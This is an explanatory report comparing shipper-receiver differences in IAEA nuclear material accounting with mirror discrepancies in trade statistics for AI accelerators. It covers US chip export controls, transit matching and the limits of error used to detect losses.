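# Shipper-receiver differences in nuclear safeguards and mirror discrepancies in chip trade statistics

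## What is being compared in each system?

A shipper-receiver difference and a mirror gap are both differences between two records of the same transfer of goods. Shipper-receiver differences arise in nuclear safeguards, the accounts and inspections that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that countries do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. When this material moves between two sites, the sending site states a quantity and the receiving site measures the quantity that arrives. Mirror gaps arise in trade statistics. The exporting and importing countries each record the flow of goods through their own customs, and their figures for semiconductors often differ by billions of dollars. Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of AI accelerators, the processors that companies use to train and run AI models, and prosecutors say smugglers have taken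 some to China anyway.

Two invented shipments with realistic figures show what each system compares. In the first, an enrichment plant fills a steel cylinder with uranium hexafluoride, the compound in which such plants process uranium, and states that the cylinder holds 1,500.0 kg of uranium. A fuel factory in another country weighs the cylinder, analyses a sample and calculates that it holds 1,498.5 kg of uranium. In the second, a manufacturer in Taiwan sells 100 AI servers to a data-centre company in Malaysia. The manufacturer's agent declares to Taiwanese customs an export of computers worth $30.0 million to Malaysia. The buyer's agent declares to Malaysian customs an import of computers worth $30.6 million from Taiwan.

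In both systems, two parties in different places report on the same physical consignment, and each is accountable to its own authority for its report. The difference between their figures should be close to zero. Anyone hiding a loss or a detour has to keep both sets of records consistent, even though someone else writes one of them. However, the evidence behind the figures is very unequal. The fuel factory measured its uranium, while the Malaysian agent most likely copied the value from the seller's invoice and added the cost of freight and insurance.

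### Nuclear material accounting

The accounts rest on the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 1970. Every party other than the five recognised nuclear-weapon states agrees to accept safeguards on all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities (IAEA, 2022, *Safeguards Glossary*). The safeguards are meant to prevent diversion of nuclear material, meaning its removal from declared peaceful use. Nuclear material includes plutonium and enriched uranium. It also includes natural uranium, depleted uranium and thorium, which a state could process into weapon material.

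Each state negotiates its safeguards agreement with the IAEA from a 1972 model text, INFCIRC/153. Under such an agreement, plant operators keep the accounts, the state passes reports on to the IAEA, and the IAEA verifies them through inspections (IAEA, *Nuclear Material Accounting Handbook*, 2008). Accountancy is the fundamental measure, and containment and surveillance (mostly seals and cameras) complement it.

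The accounts divide a country into material balance areas, each usually one whole facility. A large reprocessing plant may contain several areas, and a state may combine small users into one. The operator must be able to determine how much nuclear material enters or leaves an area in each transfer, and how much is inside whenever an inventory is due. Operators have to report material that crosses an area's boundary and some changes inside it, such as the production of plutonium in a reactor, but not movements from one room to another.

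Within an area, operators account for material in batches. A batch is a portion that the operator counts as one unit and describes with a single set of measurements or specifications. The cylinder in the example is a batch, and a group of identical fuel assemblies (the bundles of rods that go into a reactor) can be one too.

The arithmetic resembles stocktaking in a shop. A shopkeeper starts from the last count, adds deliveries, subtracts sales, and so knows what ought to be on the shelves before counting again. In a material balance area the expected stock is the book inventory, and the stock that the operator actually finds is the physical inventory:

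Book inventory = previous physical inventory + increases − decreases

Material unaccounted for = book inventory − current physical inventory

Material unaccounted for (MUF) is positive when the operator finds less material than the books record and negative when the operator finds more. MUF can be negative because the book and physical inventories both depend on measurements, which can err in either direction.

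The expected MUF depends on the form of the material. At a power reactor, the fuel comes in sealed assemblies with identification numbers, which the IAEA handbook classes as items. Staff count the assemblies and check their numbers, and don't have to open them to know how much uranium went into each. For facilities that handle only items, the handbook normally expects a MUF of zero. A fuel factory or a reprocessing plant handles bulk material, such as gas, powder, solution and scrap. Staff have to weigh, sample and analyse it, every step adds some uncertainty, and some of the material stays behind in pipes and filters, so a MUF of exactly zero would be a coincidence. The handbook therefore treats MUF as an estimate of the quantity that might have been available for diversion, not as a sign of diversion in itself, and the IAEA has to judge whether the figure is significant.

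AI servers are items in this sense, because they have serial numbers and a buyer can count them. Trade statistics lose most of that advantage because they combine the servers with all the other computers that crossed the same border in the same month, and give only the total value and weight, and sometimes the number of units.

### The shipper-receiver difference

Paragraph 114 of INFCIRC/153 defines the shipper-receiver difference. For any batch, it is the amount of nuclear material that the sending material balance area states minus the amount that the receiving area measures. For the cylinder it is 1,500.0 − 1,498.5 = 1.5 kg. It concerns one batch and two areas. MUF concerns one area and everything that happened there between two inventories. The fuel factory's balance for the period in which the cylinder arrived might look like this:

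| Entry in the fuel factory's accounts | Uranium (kg) |
|---|---|
| Physical inventory at the start | 4,000.0 |
| Receipt of the cylinder, at the shipper's figure | +1,500.0 |
| Adjustment for the shipper-receiver difference | −1.5 |
| Shipments of finished fuel | −2,000.0 |
| Book inventory | 3,498.5 |
| Physical inventory at the end | 3,496.0 |
| Material unaccounted for | 2.5 |

The factory first records the cylinder at the shipper's figure, then corrects its books to match its own measurement. Without the correction, the book inventory would be 3,500.0 kg and the MUF would be 4.0 kg, so the factory would seem to have lost 1.5 kg that it may never have received. The correction keeps a disagreement about the transfer separate from anything that happened inside the factory.

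It also helps locate a loss. If someone removed uranium from the cylinder in transit and both plants measured honestly, the shortfall would appear as a shipper-receiver difference and the factory's MUF would not change. If a worker took powder from a blending room, the shipper-receiver difference would stay at 1.5 kg and the MUF would grow. However, neither figure can distinguish theft from a badly calibrated scale.

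### Customs statistics and the mirror gap

Trade statistics begin with customs declarations. The exporter or its freight agent files one in the country of departure, and the importer or its broker files another in the country of arrival. A declaration typically gives a description of the goods, their value, their weight or number, the partner country and a product code. The code comes from the Harmonized System (HS), an international classification whose first six digits are common to the countries that use it. Integrated circuits fall under heading 8542 and computers, including servers, under 8471. American exporters file electronically through the Automated Export System. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) estimates that each submission takes three minutes. Customs officers can inspect shipments, but for most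 consignments the declaration is the only evidence.

A national statistics office or the customs service then checks the declarations for obvious errors, adds them up by product, partner country and month, and publishes the totals. The United Nations gathers the national totals in a public database. Authorities usually keep the individual declarations confidential, so an outside analyst comparing the two ends of a trade has only the totals.

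The mirror gap is the exporter's figure for a flow minus the importer's. If Taiwan records $900 million of computer exports to Malaysia in a month and Malaysia records $840 million of computer imports from Taiwan, the gap is $60 million. The 100 servers are presumably in both totals, but the published figures don't confirm this. Errors can also cancel, so the gap stays the same if one importer declares $20 million too much and another $20 million too little. A safeguards inspector can ask about a particular cylinder, but a mirror gap isn't tied to any particular shipment. Differences in timing, valuation and the treatment of goods that pass through third countries can all produce a gap even when nothing has been lost.

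Product codes limit the comparison further, because customs classify the object that crosses the border regardless of what is inside it. Miller (2025), in *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work?*, gives the example of an iPhone, which enters the United States from China as a phone. Miller estimates that the United States used about $156 billion of semiconductors in 2024, although it recorded only $40 billion of chip imports, and that a net inflow of around $50 billion more came inside other goods. The estimate is rough, because it assumes that the country uses a quarter of the world's chips, about its share of the world economy. If it used a fifth, the net inflow inside other goods would be around $20 billion. Whatever the true figure, the same classification rule applies to AI accelerators. A bare chip is recorded as an integrated circuit, but the same chip inside a server is recorded as part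 of a computer.

Customs statistics also have no counterpart to MUF. A country is somewhat like a large material balance area, in that the records cover goods crossing its border but not their movements inside, but nobody takes a physical inventory of the accelerators in Malaysia and compares it with what the import and export records imply. If the Malaysian buyer declares the 100 servers and a smuggler later takes them out of the country without papers, the records of Taiwan and Malaysia still match.

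### Which accelerators the United States controls

For chips, diversion means delivery to a user or country that export controls forbid, so what counts as diversion changes with the rules. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Department of Commerce, writes these rules. In October 2022 it introduced controls on advanced computing chips and computers that contain them, and its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) updated them.

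BIS rates a chip mainly by its total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly the number of operations it can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of those operations. The October 2023 update set its main threshold at a TPP of 4,800. The H100, a data-centre chip that the American company Nvidia introduced in 2022, has a TPP of about 15,800. Controlled chips carry the export-control code 3A090, and computers that contain them carry 4A090. Published trade statistics use HS codes instead of these export-control codes, so a total under an HS heading mixes controlled servers with ordinary ones.

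The current rules date largely from 19 November 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect. It formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme of January 2025 that the government never enforced. It also restored the earlier licence requirements for three groups of countries, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The US export regulations list these groups as D:1 (national security), D:4 (missile proliferation) and D:5 (arms embargoes). Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) notes that D:5 has more than 20 members, including China, Iran and North Korea. Macau falls under the same controls.

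The November rule added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS describes as countries with a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. Exports of advanced chips to any of the five now need a licence, unless the recipient or its ultimate parent company is headquartered in the United States and the exporter meets certain reporting requirements. The Secretary of Commerce can add more countries. The controls cover many chips that foreign factories make with American technology. If the servers in the example contain such chips, shipping them from Taiwan to Malaysia would probably need an American licence today, though it might not have needed one before November. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) describes a Los Angeles prosecution over shipments labelled for Malaysia or Singapore. Their paperwork appeared valid when they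 left because exports to those countries did not need a licence at the time.

Some licence requirements depend on the customer instead of the destination. A company with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent, in an arms-embargoed country or Macau needs a licence wherever it takes delivery. BIS confirmed in guidance of 31 May 2026 that this extends to subsidiaries abroad, according to *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). The November rule also covers rented computing power. Exporters need a licence for chips that they know will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives such companies access to more than 12 million TPP in total. That is about 760 H100-equivalents, which express computing capacity as a number of H100 chips. The example's 100 servers, with eight H100s each, would exceed this limit. Data centres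 that already sold such access have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. Commercial recommender systems, such as those used by online shops, are exempt. Remote access moves no goods across a border, so customs statistics do not record it.

The United States still allows some chip sales to China itself. President Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers, with 25% of the proceeds going to the US government, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began reviewing, case by case, applications to export such chips from the United States to China and Macau. The policy covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Among other conditions, an independent American laboratory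 has to test the chips before export, and shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what American customers receive. Exports of more powerful chips still face a presumption of denial, as do re-exports of the covered chips from third countries. BIS's summary of the November rule mentions no change to this policy.

Hong Kong complicates any comparison between these rules and trade data. American export controls treat it as part of China, but United Nations trade data, as Miller points out, count the two separately, so a chip sent from Hong Kong to the mainland appears as an export. A single licensing destination therefore has two sets of customs records, with a mirror gap between them.

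The fuel factory recorded 1.5 kg less than the enrichment plant stated, and Malaysia's import total is $60 million below Taiwan's export total. Does a gap between two records mean that goods went missing?

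## How do safeguards record a transfer and match its two reports?

In nuclear safeguards, whether a gap suggests a loss depends partly on where plant staff record it. The fuel factory records the 1.5 kg difference separately from the cylinder's receipt, so an inspector can see both the shipper's figure and the factory's correction. The IAEA also has to establish that someone reported receiving each shipment. It does this through transit matching, which pairs each reported shipment with a reported receipt. In 2016 its software could pair about 95% of transfers within countries but only 25% of transfers between them, and staff had to deal with the rest.

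### One cylinder in two sets of books

Suppose the cylinder leaves the enrichment plant on 20 March and arrives at the fuel factory on 12 April. Both governments have to notify the IAEA of the transfer in advance. According to Nardi's 1986 article in the agency's bulletin, *Transferencias internacionales de materiales nucleares*, the notice lets inspectors verify the uranium and seal the container before it travels. Under the IAEA handbook's procedure, factory staff weigh the cylinder when it arrives, calculate the difference from the shipper's figure, and either accept the cylinder or arrange to return it. A laboratory may need a few more weeks to analyse a sample.

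The IAEA requires the factory to report the receipt at the shipper's figure, 1,500.0 kg. If the factory's own measurement differs, it reports the difference as a separate inventory change. It dates this change to the day on which it determined the difference, even if the cylinder arrived weeks earlier. Each inventory change has to reach the IAEA within 30 days of the end of the month in which it happened. The factory's ledger and deadlines might look like this:

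| Date | Entry | Change (kg) | Balance (kg) | Report due |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 March | Physical inventory | | 4,000.0 | 30 April |
| 12 April | Receipt from abroad, at the shipper's figure | +1,500.0 | 5,500.0 | 30 May |
| 6 May | Shipper-receiver difference | −1.5 | 5,498.5 | 30 June |
| 10 June | Shipments of finished fuel | −2,000.0 | 3,498.5 | 30 July |
| 30 June | Physical inventory | | 3,496.0 | 30 July |
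| 30 June | Material unaccounted for | | 2.5 | 30 July |

The enrichment plant reports its shipment by 30 April and leaves its own books at 1,500.0 kg unless it finds a mistake and files a correction. *Nuclear Safeguards Reporting System Requirements Specification* (Cain, Kovacic and colleagues, 2018) sets out these conventions for programmers who write reporting software. The difference has the code DI. A positive DI lowers the receiver's inventory and a negative one raises it.

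Every quantity in a report also has a code for its origin. The factory's receipt would carry an N, which means that the weight was determined in another material balance area and the factory is reporting it for the first time. When the factory reports a weight that it determined itself, it uses an M. The codes let an analyst in Vienna tell whether a plant determined a figure itself or took it from someone else. However, as Cain and colleagues point out, an M does not always mean that the quantity was measured. A power reactor uses it for the amount of plutonium in its spent fuel, which the operator calculates.

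The factory first records the shipper's figure, so the two reports that reach the IAEA show the same quantity for the same cylinder and are easier to pair. The factory records any disagreement with that figure in a separate entry. A match therefore shows only that the factory reported the cylinder's arrival, not that the cylinder held as much uranium as the enrichment plant stated.

### What happens if nobody books the difference

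If the factory never enters the 1.5 kg, its books still contain the shipper's figure. Its physical inventory will sooner or later reflect its own measurements, because staff weigh the powder and pellets that they make from the uranium. With S for the shipper's figure and R for the receiver's:

MUF without the entry = MUF with the entry + (S − R)

For the cylinder, this gives the 4.0 kg that would look like a loss inside the factory. Leaving the difference out of the books can also hide a shortfall. Suppose the factory had measured 1,502.5 kg, or 2.5 kg more than the shipper stated, and then counted 3,500.0 kg at the end of June. With the difference in the books, the MUF would be 2.5 kg. Without it, the MUF would be zero and would not show the 2.5 kg shortfall inside the factory.

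The error may not appear at the next inventory. If the cylinder is still sealed and in storage on 30 June, staff may list it at the shipper's figure, so the books and the physical inventory match. The difference then enters the MUF only after the factory has processed the uranium. Small errors also add up. If the enrichment plant's scale read 0.1% high, the factory would show an apparent loss of 150 kg over 100 cylinders.

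A dishonest entry could hide a loss. A worker who stole 2 kg of powder and could alter the receiving records might claim that the cylinder had held 2 kg less than the factory measured. The book inventory and the physical inventory would both fall by 2 kg, so the MUF would stay the same, and the theft would look like a larger disagreement with the enrichment plant. It therefore matters who may declare a difference and on what evidence. Under the IAEA handbook, the national authority should define when and where plants may declare one, depending on the quality of their measurement systems, and set rules for reviewing the results.

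### Separate storage areas, and reactors that do not measure

Some plants organise their accounts to keep disagreements with suppliers out of the processing figures. For a bulk-handling plant such as a fuel factory, the handbook suggests three material balance areas, one each for feed storage, processing and product storage. The factory measures the cylinder in feed storage and records the 1.5 kg difference there. The cylinder then enters the processing area at the factory's own figure of 1,498.5 kg, so any MUF in that area comes from processing or from the factory's own measurements.

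The handbook gives sensitivity as another reason for the split. Suppose 3,000 of the factory's 4,000 kg are in storage as closed cylinders and finished assemblies. In a single area, uncertainty in the figures for all 4,000 kg can add to the uncertainty of the MUF, which makes a small loss from the production line harder to notice. With separate areas, staff can account for the stored material by counting and identifying items, and the processing balance covers only the remaining 1,000 kg. The split also creates more paperwork, because a movement from the storeroom to the production line now crosses a boundary and has to be reported to the IAEA.

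Power reactors are a simpler case because the operator receives sealed fuel assemblies, checks their numbers and enters the fuel manufacturer's figures. According to the IAEA handbook, shipper-receiver differences therefore don't normally arise at power reactors. The two records agree because the operator copied one from the other, much as the Malaysian importer's agent probably copied the server manufacturer's invoice. A zero difference is evidence that the right assemblies arrived, provided that someone checked the numbers and the assemblies are intact, but it isn't evidence of how much uranium the manufacturer put into them.

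### American practice

The United States has long required receivers to independently measure its most sensitive nuclear material. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian nuclear sites, described the procedure in Regulatory Guide 5.57, *Shipping and Receiving Control of Strategic Special Nuclear Material* (1980). Strategic special nuclear material is plutonium, uranium-233 and uranium enriched to 20% or more, so the guide would not cover a cylinder of ordinary reactor-grade uranium. Regulatory guides describe methods that NRC staff accept, and licensees may propose others.

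The NRC gave five purposes for having the shipper and the receiver each identify and measure the material:

- to detect loss or theft between the two sites
- to find and correct clerical and handling errors
- to detect false or mistaken shipping data
- to make sure that someone notices and corrects measurement bias
- to stop one licensee from transferring its "inventory difference", the American term for MUF, to another.

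Suppose a plant finds 4 kg less material than its books show, and then states 4 kg more on its next shipment than the container holds. The extra 4 kg comes off its books, and the shortfall disappears. If the receiver copies the stated figure, it unknowingly takes over the shortfall and will have a MUF of 4 kg to explain at its next inventory. If it measures the contents instead, it finds a shipper-receiver difference of 4 kg within days, while the two sites can still compare samples and records.

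The shipper and receiver both record a transfer on the same document, Form 741, the Nuclear Material Transaction Report. Under the 1980 guide, the shipper started the form on the day of shipment if the material contained at least one gram of plutonium, uranium-233 or uranium-235. The receiver added its own measurement within 10 days of receipt. If it couldn't finish in time, it confirmed that the containers and gross quantities had arrived, and then had until day 30 to report measured values. For scrap and irradiated material, which could take longer, the receiver provisionally accepted the shipper's values and filed a corrected form later. Until then, the two sites' figures could agree without any independent check.

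To protect the material between the two measurements, the shipper puts a tamper-indicating seal on each container immediately after sampling or assaying it, then checks the seal before dispatch. The receiver verifies the seals, counts and weighs the containers and, where possible, makes a quick radiation measurement before the slower quantitative analysis. If the seals are intact, any difference is less likely to come from theft in transit and more likely to come from the two plants' measurements or paperwork.

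If a seal is damaged, the receiver immediately reseals the container in front of the people who delivered it and isolates it. If the weight or radiation reading suggests that someone has removed material, the receiver notifies the NRC immediately, and both the NRC and the shipper may watch the full measurement. Even if the contents seem in order, the receiver must measure them within 48 hours and invite the shipper to attend.

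When the measurements disagree, the receiver's nuclear material manager first confirms the discrepancy in person, together with the employee who found it, and then tries to resolve it with the shipper. If that fails, the receiver informs the regional NRC office. Under the guide, these steps apply only to differences that are too large for measurement error to explain and above a minimum weight.

Waste was an exception because burial grounds did not have to measure what arrived, so someone could have used a waste drum to smuggle material out of a plant. The NRC therefore asked for stronger checks at the shipping plant. The plant could assign two people without access to the processing and storage areas to measure each drum together, use a team of three, or have an outside party verify the measurement.

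For material under IAEA safeguards, the current federal rule, *Inventory change reports* in the eCFR, still requires the transaction report and keeps the receiver's 10-day deadline. The shipper now has until the close of business on the next working day. The NRC has since moved most of its accounting requirements from Part 70 of the federal regulations, which the guide cites, to Part 74, so the guide's 30-day allowance and its detailed steps for seals and waste are best read as describing practice in 1980.

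### How transit matching works

Two sites using Form 741 fill in the same document, but the IAEA receives separate reports from two governments and has to work out which belong together. As Nardi described it in 1986, the agency loads each report into a database and checks that it is valid. The software then lists all international shipments and keeps searching for a corresponding report from the country named as the destination. When it finds one, it marks the shipment as matched. The agency set strict criteria so that the software would rarely pair the wrong reports, and as a result staff had to match most shipments by hand.

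The results for the early 1980s, as they stood at the end of May 1986, show how much work that was:

| Year of shipment | Shipment records | Matched by software | Matched by hand | Unmatched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1982 | 19,600 | 2,995 | 16,309 | 296 |
| 1983 | 20,116 | 2,824 | 17,116 | 176 |
| 1984 | 20,295 | 5,474 | 14,568 | 253 |
| 1985 | 20,670 | 5,416 | 13,390 | 1,864 |

One physical shipment usually needs several of these records. The 1985 records covered only 479 shipments of unirradiated low-enriched uranium, for example, and 42 of unirradiated plutonium.

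Thirty years later the volume was much larger. *Best Practices for NPT Transit Matching* (Gilligan, Snow and colleagues, 2016), a report from Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, put it at about 900,000 nuclear material transactions a year. Around 500,000 were transfers within or between countries, and the rest were presumably changes inside a single area. The software matched about 95% of the domestic transfers and 25% of the foreign ones.

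The foreign match rate had barely changed since the mid-1980s, when software matched 27% of the shipment records for 1984 and 26% of those for 1985 (see the table above). The comparison is rough because the IAEA may not have counted transfers the same way in both periods, but it suggests that three decades of better computers did little to improve matching.

Gilligan and colleagues do not divide the 500,000 transfers into domestic and foreign, so the number left for staff to match is uncertain. If a tenth were foreign, staff would have had to match about 37,500 foreign transfers and 22,500 domestic ones a year. *The Application of Expert System Techniques to International Transit Matching* (Costantini, 1990) describes a program that has helped staff by suggesting likely pairs since January 1989, when it replaced a manual method. Costantini writes that matching reports are often hidden among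 a large number of other transactions.

### Why software fails on foreign transfers

The most common obstacle Nardi identified is the batch name. The software required the shipper and the receiver to give the same name, but the receiver often didn't know the shipper's name for the batch or needed a different one for its own operations. If the enrichment plant reports batch "EU-0417" and the fuel factory reports batch "F-22", an exact comparison of names won't match them. Receivers may report the shipper's name alongside their own, and the IAEA encourages this. Whitaker, Gilligan and Oakberg (2015) describe mixed success in *Correlating Container IDs with Batch Names to Increase the Efficiency and Timeliness*. They propose linking batch names to the number on the container, which stays the same when the batch name changes. This is similar to matching AI servers by serial number. At the time,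 the IAEA did not require states to report container numbers.

A factory may also split or combine batches on arrival. It may receive four cylinders as one batch and record each as a separate batch, or combine several small deliveries into one. *Transit Matching Blockchain Prototype* (Frazar, Joslyn and colleagues, 2019) covers all the combinations, from one shipment and one receipt to many of each. A program that matches each shipment to a single receipt will fail on most of these combinations, even when all the material has arrived.

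Another cause is that some reports are voluntary. Comprehensive safeguards agreements oblige states to declare transfers within fixed periods, but nuclear-weapon states do so voluntarily (Gilligan, Oakberg and Whitaker, 2014, *Transit Matching for International Safeguards*). Under the voluntary arrangement, INFCIRC/207, a shipper may report a transfer that the receiver doesn't, and neither has to supply all the details that an ordinary report contains. This affects a large share of transfers, since nuclear-weapon states took part in most of them, at least when Nardi was writing.

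Late reports are a less serious problem because most eventually arrive. A receiver may have up to two months after delivery to report, and the shipment may have spent weeks at sea before that. At the end of May 1986, the IAEA had matched 47% of that year's shipment records, compared with 91% for 1985 and 99% for 1984. Participants in the 2016 Oak Ridge project, from the United States, Canada, Japan, Euratom and the IAEA, concluded that inaccurate reports were now delaying the work more than late ones. Software can match a late report as soon as it arrives, but two reports can remain unmatched indefinitely if the shipper has entered the wrong country code and the receiver has used its own batch name.

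Domestic transfers avoid most of these difficulties because one national authority receives both reports. It can require common codes and compare the reports before sending them to the IAEA. For an import or export, as Cain and colleagues observe, a government has only its own side's records and must ask its trading partner for confirmation.

### What happens to the unmatched transfers

When neither software nor staff can find a receipt, the IAEA contacts the governments involved. Every six months it sends each state a statement of its unconfirmed transfers. Every quarter it also sends importing states a list of shipments that other countries report sending them. The authorities then ask their plants, or each other, what happened, and the IAEA circulates a list of national contacts to help with this. It gives priority to larger quantities, handles tiny ones such as milligram samples separately,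 and can have inspectors follow up a case on site.

Many explanations for unmatched reports are mundane. At a workshop for the 2016 report, Gilligan and colleagues gave participants invented cases to solve. In one, an exporter had named a receiving facility that no longer operated. In another, a state had already reported an export when the ship had mechanical trouble and brought the material back. Each case would leave an unmatched shipment in the database, even though no uranium was missing.

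The quantities support the same reading, at least for the 1980s. Nardi writes that the shipments from 1982 to September 1985 that remained unmatched involved far less than a significant quantity, which is roughly the amount of nuclear material from which someone could make a nuclear explosive. That is reassuring, but Nardi was an official describing his own agency's work, and the 2016 report gives no comparable figure for later years. The report warns states against leaving transfers unresolved for "months, years, or even decades", which suggests that some do. It also proposed that the IAEA publish unmatched transfers by country in its annual safeguards report, to give governments a reason to clear them up.

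The match rates may have improved since then. Frazar and colleagues still gave 95% and 25% in 2019, but they took those figures from a February 2017 study. They built a prototype in which states would post transfers to a shared, tamper-resistant ledger and software would try to match each one immediately. They expected it to detect diversions sooner, give each attempted match a score that could guide inspections, and raise confidence in the IAEA's conclusions. They said ordinary workflow software could also provide the faster matching and the scores.

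### Material that the exporter can no longer locate

A matched receipt confirms that material arrived, but an exporter may also want to know where it is years later. *Enhancing Transit Matching Outcomes Using Objective Data Analytics* (Dessaules, Meehan and colleagues, 2018) reports that the United States has exported more than 380,000 tonnes of nuclear material to over 45 countries since the mid-1950s. The agreements behind these exports forbid any military use. American agencies keep a national database of nuclear imports and exports, but once the material arrives, the receiving country may process it or move it to another site without telling them.

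In 2011 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the government could not fully account for this material. The cooperation agreements did not require partner countries to report regularly how much they held or where. Partners generally had to supply inventory information on request, but the responsible agencies had not systematically asked for it. The auditors cited a 1993 exercise in which the NRC and other agencies could verify the location of only 1,160 kg of an estimated 17,500 kg of American highly enriched uranium overseas.

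The other 16,340 kg were not necessarily missing, since the countries that held the uranium kept their own accounts, some of them under IAEA safeguards. The United States had records of what it had sent but no current inventory to compare them with, so it could not calculate a difference. The auditors suggested that Congress consider having the agencies compile an inventory of American nuclear material abroad, and recommended regularly reconciling records with partner countries. The agencies generally considered the recommendations unnecessary.

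## How do safeguards decide that a difference matters?

Safeguards staff compare a difference with its limit of error, which is twice the standard deviation of the difference. For the cylinder at the fuel factory, the limit would be about 4.7 kg of uranium if both plants measure as well as the IAEA expects. A difference of 1.5 kg is unremarkable, since measurement error alone would produce a difference at least that large about half the time.

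A difference above the limit gives staff a reason to look for a cause but doesn't show what the cause is. At the Japanese reprocessing plant at Tokai, a difference of 206 kg of plutonium built up over 25 years, and about half of it turned out to have gone into the plant's waste tanks. At Thorp in England, a difference of a few per cent led staff to a leak of roughly 20 tonnes of dissolved uranium.

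### Where the limit of error comes from

The test assumes that measurement error is the only reason the two figures differ. *Uncertain to Unambiguous* (Coleman, 2023), a methods paper from the American fuel manufacturer Westinghouse, explains why this assumption is useful even though it is sometimes false. The limit makes no allowance for clerical mistakes, unmeasured losses, uncorrected biases or theft. If one of these occurs, it adds to the difference without widening the limit, so staff are more likely to notice it.

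A plant calculates how much uranium-235 a cylinder holds by multiplying three results. Staff weigh the cylinder and subtract its known empty weight to get the weight of the contents. A laboratory analyses a sample to find what fraction of the contents is uranium, and what fraction of the uranium is uranium-235. Sampling adds its own error, because a few grams may not represent the whole cylinder.

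Each step has random and systematic errors. Random errors change from one measurement to the next, so they shrink when staff average several results. Systematic errors stay the same. If staff calibrated a scale with a slightly wrong reference weight, it will misread every cylinder in the same direction, however often they repeat the weighing. For one party, Coleman's model amounts to:

Variance = M² × (w_r²/n_w + u_r²/n_u + i_r²/n_i + w_s² + u_s² + i_s²)

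M is the mass of uranium-235. The letters w, u and i stand for the relative standard deviations of the weighing, the uranium analysis and the isotopic analysis, with r for the random part and s for the systematic part. The random parts of the two analyses include sampling. Each n is the number of measurements, and it divides only the random terms. The two parties' variances then add up:

Limit of error = 2 × √(shipper's variance + receiver's variance)

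Adding the two variances assumes that the plants' errors are independent. If both laboratories calibrate against the same reference material, some of their systematic errors cancel and the true limit is a little narrower. Coleman suggests that a receiver that doesn't know the shipper's variance can double its own if the two plants use similar equipment. Audits can check whether doubling is reasonable.

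Plants estimate the random part by measuring the same thing repeatedly. For the systematic part, Coleman combines the results of measuring known standards, the uncertainty on each standard's certificate, and the smallest step the instrument can display. A plant may lose material without noticing if it overstates its variances, and will search for material it never had if it understates them.

### Four cylinders of uranium hexafluoride

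Fuel factories commonly receive uranium hexafluoride in a standard steel cylinder called a 30B. Suppose a shipment has four cylinders, each containing 1,540 kg of uranium enriched to 4.95% uranium-235. Together they hold about 305 kg of uranium-235.

If each party's total has a relative standard deviation of 0.1%, its standard deviation is 305 g. The standard deviation of the difference is √(305² + 305²), or about 430 g, and the limit of error is twice that, about 860 g.

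The 0.1% is only a round number. More realistic figures come from the IAEA's *International Target Values for Measurement Uncertainties in Safeguarding Nuclear Materials* (2022), which lists the uncertainties that an ordinary plant laboratory or an inspector should achieve under normal conditions. The IAEA first estimates them from a database of more than 30 years of inspectors' measurements, each paired with the value that the state declared, and outside specialists then review them. They are goals, not legal requirements. For low-enriched uranium hexafluoride, one set of common methods has these values:

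| Source of error | Random (%) | Systematic (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Weighing on a platform scale | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Sampling for uranium content | 0.05 | not yet defined |
| Uranium content, by gravimetry | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Sampling for isotopes | 0.10 | not yet defined |
| Isotopes, by gas-source mass spectrometry | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The squares of the random values add up to 0.0200. If both plants measure each of the four cylinders once, this falls to a quarter, 0.0050. The squares of the systematic values add up to 0.0075 and don't shrink, because the same scale and the same laboratory handled all four cylinders. The total is 0.0125, and its square root gives each party a relative standard deviation of 0.112%. For 305 kg of uranium-235:

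- each party's standard deviation is 341 g
- the standard deviation of the difference is 482 g
- the limit of error is 964 g.

The 0.1% was therefore a fair guess, but the limit depends on the instruments. With a gyroscopic scale, which has target values of 0.02%, the limit falls to about 860 g. Combining the platform scale with titration for the uranium content and thermal ionisation mass spectrometry for the isotopes raises it to about 1,520 g. All these limits are slightly too low because they treat the undefined systematic sampling errors as zero.

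If both plants used the methods in the table, repeating every step indefinitely would lower the limit only to about 750 g, because the systematic errors would remain.

### How large a loss the test would catch

A loss equal to the limit of error has only an even chance of detection, because measurement error is as likely to hide part of it as to exaggerate it. To exceed the limit 95% of the time, the loss has to be larger by another 1.645 standard deviations:

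Loss detected 95% of the time = (2 + 1.645) × 482 g ≈ 1,760 g

That is 0.6% of the shipment. The round figure of 0.1% per party would give about 1,570 g. Staff would notice a 500 g loss about 17% of the time.

A single shipment could lose only about 2% of the IAEA's significant quantity for low-enriched uranium (75 kg of uranium-235) before the test became very likely to flag it. Repeated small thefts are harder to catch. When nothing is missing, measurement error pushes the difference above the upper limit in 2.3% of shipments. If a thief took 100 g from every shipment, that share would rise only to 3.6%.

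Many receivers skip the laboratory work and only weigh the cylinders. Weighing is more sensitive to theft in transit because it leaves out the errors of sampling and analysis. With the platform scale's target values, the limit for four cylinders is equivalent to about 480 g of uranium-235, and staff would have a 95% chance of detecting a removal of about 880 g. But weighing wouldn't reveal that someone had replaced enriched material with the same weight of natural uranium hexafluoride.

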